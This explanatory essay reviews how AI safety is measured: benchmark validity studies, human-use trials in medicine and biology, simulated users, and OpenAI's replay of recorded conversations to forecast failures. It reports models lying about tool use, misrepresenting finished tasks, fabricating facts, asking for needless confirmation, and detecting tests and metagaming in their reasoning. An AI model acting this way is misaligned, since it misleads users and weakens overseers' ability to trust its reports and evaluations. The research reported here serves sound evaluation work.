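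Some situations are too dangerous to test with real people. Researchers can't send suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot, but they can write the messages such a teenager might send and see how it responds.

### How one suite turns a reply into a score

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark suite focused on American adolescents. Its scenarios cover problems such as self-injury and suicide attempts. A fictional teenager may state the problem directly, hint at it, put it into a role-play or reveal it over several messages.

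Suppose a teenager has attempted suicide but only hints at it. The model under test replies, and a second model grades the reply on five therapeutic skills, including building an alliance with the teenager and responding to their needs. The researchers then average how far the reply falls short on each skill, based on those grades.

They then multiply the average by a weight for the scenario's severity. The weights come from a four-level scale used in children's mental health care, which experts converted to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. An equally poor reply counts ten times as much at the highest level as at the second-lowest. Finally, the researchers multiply the result by an estimate of how many such conversations teenagers have with each chatbot a month.

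For suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of replies from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the threshold for "Good". Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Yu and colleagues attributed 59% of teenage use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude, a ratio of about 20. Per conversation, the estimated burden was higher for Claude Sonnet 5, at about 0.52 compared with about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total would help a regulator decide where to look first, while the figure per conversation would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

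The researchers present the suite as a proof of concept and say that the burden doesn't measure actual harm. They observed no teenagers and had to assume how often teenagers have these conversations. The grader is also a weak point. It agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, too few for a precise estimate. Most disagreements arose when the expert read a meaning beyond the explicit wording, which is worrying because the suite deliberately includes hints.

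### Known risks and difficult prompts

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks before building their own suite, which departs from common practice. Of the 210, 68% used only a single message and reply, and 79% used mainly or only pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

The reviewers judged that 170 of the benchmarks tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of requests for dangerous information. Another 33 searched for new examples of already understood risks, and just two looked for kinds of failure nobody had anticipated. The reviewers coded the papers by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

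Benchmark authors also tend to pick prompts that models handle badly, as OpenAI did for its set of difficult conversations, so the failure rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Yu and colleagues suggest a rough correction:

estimated rate in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In a 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. If the model failed at its benchmark rates in actual use, then in every 100,000 requests it would fail to refuse about 1 concerning self-harm and 7 concerning hate or toxicity. The failure rate for hate or toxicity was about twice the rate for self-harm in the benchmark, but the estimated number of failures in actual use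 is about six times as high.

This corrects for how common the requests are, but not for how difficult they are. If the benchmark's prompts are trickier than the ones people usually type, both estimates are too high. The formula also counts every refusal as a success, which is a poor rule for prompts about self-harm, because a person in distress needs more than a refusal.

### Leaked answers and perfect scores

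Published benchmarks soon become less reliable because their questions, or close paraphrases, end up in the text that companies use to train new models, a problem called contamination. A model that has seen the approved answers to a safety test may reproduce them without behaving any better elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues add that the same thing can happen even if the questions stay secret, because a task defined precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained for, using very similar tasks. Keeping the questions private reduces contamination, but outsiders then can't repeat the test.

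Benchmarks can also make a model look less capable than it is. An AI agent may fail a task because a website blocks it or limits how many requests it can send. This is a worse problem in tests of dangerous skills than in tests of useful ones, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every good model gets nearly everything right. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that a saturated test may still work well on weaker models. It can also help detect regressions, since a new model that fails a test every earlier one passed has probably got worse at something.

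### What a score is a score of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A test can give consistent results without measuring that property. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly all the articles had a weakness in at least one area relevant to validity.

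About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. This was especially common in alignment benchmarks, where people understand targets such as "harmlessness" in different ways. About 27% of the articles used convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easily available. Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. Kaffee and colleagues' prompts about AI companions have a similar weakness because they came from people who chose to post on Reddit.

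Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test with 100 questions, chance can easily produce a five-point gap between two equally good models, so some published rankings are probably poor evidence of which model is better.

The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. Desai and colleagues provide more direct evidence about safety benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks measuring the same property should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge generally did so, but those for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often agreed weakly or not at all. In some pairs, models that ranked higher on one benchmark tended to rank lower on the other.

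The scoring method affected how models ranked more than the subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things. This is a concern for automated grading because part of a model's score may reflect how well its style suits the judge.

BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, can end up measuring reasoning ability instead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Across 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a company could improve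 its reported bias score just by making its model better at reasoning.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because bias may be several different things. A model can be fair about gender and unfair about race. Some safety benchmarks also gave the expected results. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, which is what researchers had designed tests of excessive caution to detect. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation of models.

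### The same model in the company's app

Researchers usually test a model through an API, which lets a program send it messages directly. But most people use a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and settings. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts by both routes to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within seconds of each other and five times each.

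Across nine benchmarks, the models scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the apps. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the API's settings to reproduce the apps' behaviour didn't reliably close the gap.

Companies don't reveal which version of a model answers in the app, so the researchers may sometimes have compared slightly different models. They also turned off memory and, where they could, web search. Many people leave these on, so the product they use may differ from the tested model by more than 3.4 points.

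### When people ask the questions

Several studies have compared a model's score with what people achieve when they use the model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, and gave each question to a model alone, to people alone, and to people who could talk to the model. The main study had 650 paid participants, who earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer.

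When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. The gap shrank to 9 points among people who could ask the chatbot straight away, and to 5 among people who had first tried the question themselves. Users left out parts of the question, which hurt the stronger model. They also sometimes noticed mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them.

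The model's accuracy on a question also poorly predicted how people using the model would do on it. The correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been around 0.9 if they had performed just like the model alone. The test format was part of the problem. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, its accuracy differed from people's by 21 points on average. Letting it write freely halved that difference.

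Both models are from 2024, so the exact gaps are out of date. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for users to catch, but when a user leaves out part of a question, the model still can't answer that part without asking.

### The Oxford medical trial

Researchers at Oxford found a much larger gap in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), 1,298 British adults played patients in ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student developing a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

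When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of people using the models. Using the models made no significant difference to people's choice of what to do.

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the information got lost.

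| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The model that scored lowest when tested alone did best in conversation, although the margins of error in the last column overlap. The first loss, of about 26 points on average, happened partly because people didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user began with only some of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. The models also reacted erratically to small differences in wording. Two users described very similar signs of bleeding around the brain, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

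The second loss was larger, as a relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of conversations but in about a third of people's final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Chatbots with more medical knowledge wouldn't by themselves solve this, because the conversation often already included the right answer.

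Scores on exam questions did not predict the poor results of people using the models. The team tested the models on 236 questions from a medical licensing benchmark that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

The team collected its data between August and October 2024. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would reduce the first loss, and at giving a clear recommendation, which would reduce the second. The participants were also acting from a script. A real patient can feel where it hurts and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, but the trial is good evidence that an exam score can't replace a test with people.

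### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models also score better than experts on some written tests of virology and laboratory troubleshooting, which raises the fear that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Nobody can test that directly, so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little experience to carry out the same kinds of steps with a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes.

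The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to order. The trial took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time.

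Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models helped more with the early stages. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

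So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. By the formula for comparing rates, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% only if the rate reached about 22%. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all or may have more than doubled a novice's chances.

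The result applies to the models of mid-2025 and to beginners with four hours of training in using them. Better models could fix the failures the team describes, such as wrong sequences, so it would be a mistake to cite the trial as reassurance about the models of late 2026 without running it again with them.

### An AI aid in Kenyan clinics

A model can also do more good in use than the Oxford trial suggests. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

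Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where officers had the tool. Several authors work for Penda or OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in the result. The measured benefit was larger when language models reviewed the records instead of doctors. With GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the reviewer, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so a benchmark that relied on that grader would have overstated the tool's benefit.

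Fewer errors in the records didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a later randomised trial by a mostly different team, with 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had AI, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

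The share of patients seen at each clinic differed between the two groups. After adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Detecting a fall in the 14-day failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would have taken about 10,800 patients in each group, and the trial had about 4,700. A 14-day outcome may also miss some of the most valuable cases in which the tool helps. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. A child sent home with that condition might have seemed fine two weeks later.

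GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford trial, so any benchmark score for it would have been the same in both places, but the setup around the model was very different. Penda's officers knew which symptoms to write down, and the tool read their notes without anyone having to ask it the right question. Officers used an earlier version, which they had to consult by clicking a button, in only about 60% of visits.

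As in Oxford, though, much of the good advice had no effect because people didn't act on it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the randomised trial and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice in full less than 20% of the time.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Trials like these are slow, so many researchers have a second model play the user. The Oxford team did this with its own scenarios. It gave a language model the patient's script, told it to consult one of the three chatbots, and repeated each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times.

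The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients made the right choice about what to do or all ten made the wrong one. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients weren't reliably hard for people. The relationship was weak for choosing what to do and absent for naming conditions, so a company couldn't have corrected its simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

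Simulations improve when researchers train them on real conversations. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of the ChatBench data, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions rose by more than 0.2. This suggests that the Oxford result partly reflects a crude simulator, which was given only a script and some instructions. But the improved simulator was trained on conversations in which people answered multiple-choice questions with two particular models, and it may not predict how people would use a better model.

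Simulated users are still useful for finding failures. If a chatbot encourages a simulated teenager to hide an eating disorder, its developers should fix that whether or not the teenager was realistic. To estimate how often such failures will happen, or which of two models will cause fewer, researchers need a simulator they have checked against people in the same kind of conversation. A check on one subject may not carry over to another. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, for example, simulated users suggested a decline in safety that its live experiment didn't show. For emotional dependence, the check would need real conversations with people who are becoming dependent, which are much harder to collect than answers to mathematics questions.

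## Replaying recorded conversations instead of testing on live users

A simulated user's messages only approximate what a real person would write, but a company with a working chatbot already has millions of messages from real people. In a deployment simulation, the company tests a new model on these messages before release. No user receives the new replies, so a harmful reply does no direct damage.

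Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on the company's GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

### The five steps

The company first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps only the part of each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This part, called the conversation prefix, may be a single request for a recipe or twenty messages about a divorce. Because the messages are chosen at random, each kind of conversation makes up about the same share of the sample as it does of ordinary use.

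In the second step, the new model writes one reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. The simulation of that conversation ends after the reply.

An automated program then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. In the fourth step, the researchers add anything important it finds to their list, fix the grading instructions for every item, and have a second model count the failures. If it finds 12 in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.

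In the last step, after release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. Most benchmark suites have no such step. A score of 97% on a set of difficult prompts doesn't give a forecast for ordinary use, such as 12 failures per 100,000 replies, that could turn out to be wrong.

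For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful behavior, such as inventing the results of a web search.

The sample covers only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone discussing a painful subject may be more likely to choose a temporary chat, so the measured rates may not hold for the conversations that matter most.

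### Forecasts and outcomes

The team compared replay with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts when deciding whether to release a model. The second method assumed that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

A company deciding on a release first wants to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Across three releases, the researchers found 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and results from the hard prompts were available for comparison. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

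Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Neither the old model nor the new one failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores couldn't show the direction of any change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. The extremism cases still count in replay's favor, because a saturated test can't reveal a change, but replay's lead rests on very few cases. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

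The rates themselves were harder to forecast. The table shows three GPT-5.4 forecasts that were closer to the outcome than the previous model's rate was, then three that were further away. All figures are failures per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
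| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. The error for emotional reliance was smaller but more troubling, because the forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate and the actual rate was two and a half times the previous model's.

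Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts from replay and actual outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Even a crude forecast will correlate with the outcome, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for simply assuming that the previous model's rates would not change. The median error is about 1.5 times for both methods, but the worst error was about 5 times for assuming no change and 21 times for replay.

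The team's formal test also found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates. It used a penalty that is smallest when the forecast equals the true rate. For a forecast *p* and an actual rate *q*, the average penalty per reply is:

penalty = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This penalty gives common failures more weight. Underestimating the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 added more to the penalty than underestimating the rarer calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The result also depends heavily on individual categories. Replay would have had the lower average penalty if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have done much worse if lying about tools, its best category, were excluded. Twenty categories from one release are too few to settle which method is better.

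Replay predicted the rate after release better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This pattern is partly built into the comparison, because using the previous rate as the prediction assumes no change, which must be badly wrong when the rate changes a lot. Nobody knows before release which rates will change.

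The timing weakens the evidence further. The team publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they didn't significantly beat either simpler method. After the release, the team improved its replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat the hard prompts, but the team later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. Correcting them left only a borderline advantage over the hard prompts, which the researchers don't treat as confirmation. The team discloses all of this. The GPT-5.4 rates in the table are forecasts it made before seeing the results, but with a system it had changed after the model's release.

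### Two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones people will have with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate)

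The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, since the model and the environment are the same in both replays. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the same model answers the same kind of conversation in both cases. The two errors can cancel. For example, if old prefixes double the measured rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

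The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between their system for generating replies and the one ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should improve, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask.

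Choosing more recent conversations may also help. The team drew its prefixes from the entire time the previous model was in use, then found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also changed system prompts during those periods, so some of the variation may have come from those changes rather than from users.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running its automated search on a replay of that release. OpenAI could therefore have known about the behaviour before release, but this was an easy case because the behaviour was fairly common.

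For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations, found nothing new, and concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average, and fewer than ten only about 0.5% of the time. The conclusion assumes that the search always finds a behaviour with ten or more examples, which one retrospective success does little to support.

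### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or worse because its actions appear to have no consequences. Replay should reduce this problem, since the messages come from people who weren't testing the model.

Williams and colleagues, whose figures appear below, checked this with GPT-5.2. One copy of the model wrote the replies, and another read each conversation and labelled it as a test or as real use. Other monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. They looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test (a test for misbehaviour such as deception or cheating) and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the model.

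| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Tests of ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector labelled real and replayed conversations as tests at nearly the same rate. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, which resemble tests.

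The contrast with traditional tests is less surprising given that the detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests already use real traffic and don't have this problem. Replay therefore has a large advantage over artificial tests, but probably a smaller one over the hard prompts that OpenAI was already using.

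The lower rates for replay in the table may even point to a flaw, since a replay in which nothing unexpected happens may avoid suspicion by being too simple. In comments on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes a model suspect a test during a replay. The person who replied mentioned tools that return errors and files that have changed since the model last looked at them, and thought this was why models suspect tests less often in replays than in real use, unless the researchers also simulate the tools.

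GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations in this experiment. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and can read its replies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether traces of the original model matter. The researchers took conversations with six models, removed up to nine messages from the end, and had other models write new ones. Models then judged whether each conversation looked like a test.

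The original model still affected the scores no matter how many messages the researchers replaced, accounting for 8% to 11% of the variation. The judges consistently rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. Each combination used only about 30 conversations, but the pattern held for every family of judge. This effect should matter less when OpenAI uses one GPT-5 model to replay conversations with the previous one. It could matter more when researchers use one company's conversations to test another company's model, so Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family as the model being tested.

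They also found that models judging real coding-agent sessions mistook them for tests about half the time. OpenAI's figure of 5.38% is therefore specific to ChatGPT conversations and to the detector and question OpenAI used.

### Detecting a test and acting differently

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked about where each came from. The models would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each company's family did best. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model would think about the question unprompted. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the study measured only recognition.

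*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined both recognition and behaviour in models with downloadable weights. The best of 37 models scored 71% on the same kind of measure, below a human score of 82%, and 13 of the models did no better than chance. When the researchers varied the style of a prompt separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 62%, and several models that had seemed good at detection dropped to about chance because they had mostly learned what a benchmark question looks like.

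The team then tested whether the wording of a request affected behaviour by giving one small model 2,587 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the situation was presented as real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but clear compliance barely changed because most of the difference was an increase in ambiguous answers.

In a second experiment, 35 models complied with harmful requests at an average rate of 18.0% without special framing. The rate fell to 12.2% when the researchers told the models that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they told them that a grader would assess the answer. Being told that the situation was real should not have made the models more cautious if they behaved well only under observation, so they may have been responding to any hint that the answer mattered.

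Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of awareness across models. Only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, a strong negative one (−0.79) between a model's ability to spot tests and its resistance to changes in framing. Because the other measures were only weakly related, the researchers conclude that no single awareness score can reliably predict how safely a model will behave in real use. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect sizes may not apply to the leading commercial models.

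In OpenAI's study, monitors reading GPT-5.2's reasoning also judged that thoughts about testing affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays. This is some evidence in favour of replay, although the monitors can't detect an influence that the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

### Replaying the work of agents

A chatbot's reply can be graded as soon as it is written, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions, such as opening files, running programs or sending requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. The files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the replay is meant to predict.

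Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model simulate the tools. If the agent tries to list the contents of a folder, this tool simulator writes what the computer would probably have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose only from sessions for which they had the full state of the code.

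A simulator working from general knowledge would often guess wrong, so the team gave it four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that the same action could produce the same result, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run some commands for real
- a searchable collection of past actions and their results
- read-only access to network services

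To measure realism, the team showed another model a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator against this detector over eight rounds, while also improving the detector, so a different detector might still find clues.

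When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margins of error of those in the real sessions. Comparing these rates is more useful than checking whether a session looks realistic, because a realistic-looking session can still lead a model to misbehave more or less often than real work does. When the same sessions were replayed with GPT-5.5, it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI learned this before releasing it. OpenAI also used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in a simulation for GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

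The simulator works best when the new agent does roughly what the recorded one did. If a more capable agent tries something the recorded one never attempted, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. This is a problem for safety researchers, who would most want to see unusual actions.

### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only OpenAI has access to its private logs, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Other researchers gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to let their anonymized chats be released. OpenAI's team took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models write the final replies, and compared the failure rates with those in its private data.

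Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 based on WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but an outsider who used these forecasts to choose between two models would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

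Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report results from a wider set of five OpenAI models. About 95% of the estimates from WildChat were within a factor of roughly 11 of the real rate. Old conversations can also reveal a new model's own faults. Replayed WildChat conversations showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the models in the original conversations never did it.

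WildChat was much weaker for faults connected with agents. The average error was about 37 times larger for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to such work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, though a few very large errors can dominate an average like this. WildChat was weaker here because few of the sampled conversations resembled a long task that involves tools. About two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

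Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to judge. When graders couldn't see it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for models that hid their uncertainty, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model was uncertain.

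Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. A GPT-5.4 judge classified each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

This could mean that everyday conversations reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that both rankings mostly reflect general quality, since a model that invents facts or follows instructions badly will do poorly on either. Sheahan and Carroll consider both explanations possible. The second is a reason not to treat a good rank as evidence that a model is safe in an emergency. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI judge gave almost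 the same ranking, but this doesn't remove the concern.

### Use in releases and outside checks

OpenAI now uses replay when it prepares a release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol based on conversations with GPT-5.5. The company compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one to cancel out errors common to both. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and bad replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

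Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2, which suggests that the environment had improved. This test leaves out any change in what people ask the new model, so it measures only part of a forecast's error.

The company couldn't complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay system too much since making those forecasts to compare them fairly with real rates. It says it will prioritize such checks. Without them, the forecasts lose their main advantage over a benchmark score, so a company should keep a copy of the system behind each forecast until it has checked the outcome.

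The main validation comes from OpenAI, which supplied the models, conversations and most of the graders, and which benefits if the method looks good. Li and colleagues independently checked whether replacing the last messages removes traces of the original model, but they didn't test whether the forecasts were accurate. The strongest independent evidence would come from another laboratory publishing forecasts from its own logs and then reporting how accurate they were. Williams and colleagues urge other companies to test public conversations such as WildChat against their private data, which would show whether WildChat's partial success is specific to OpenAI's models.

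### What a replay leaves out

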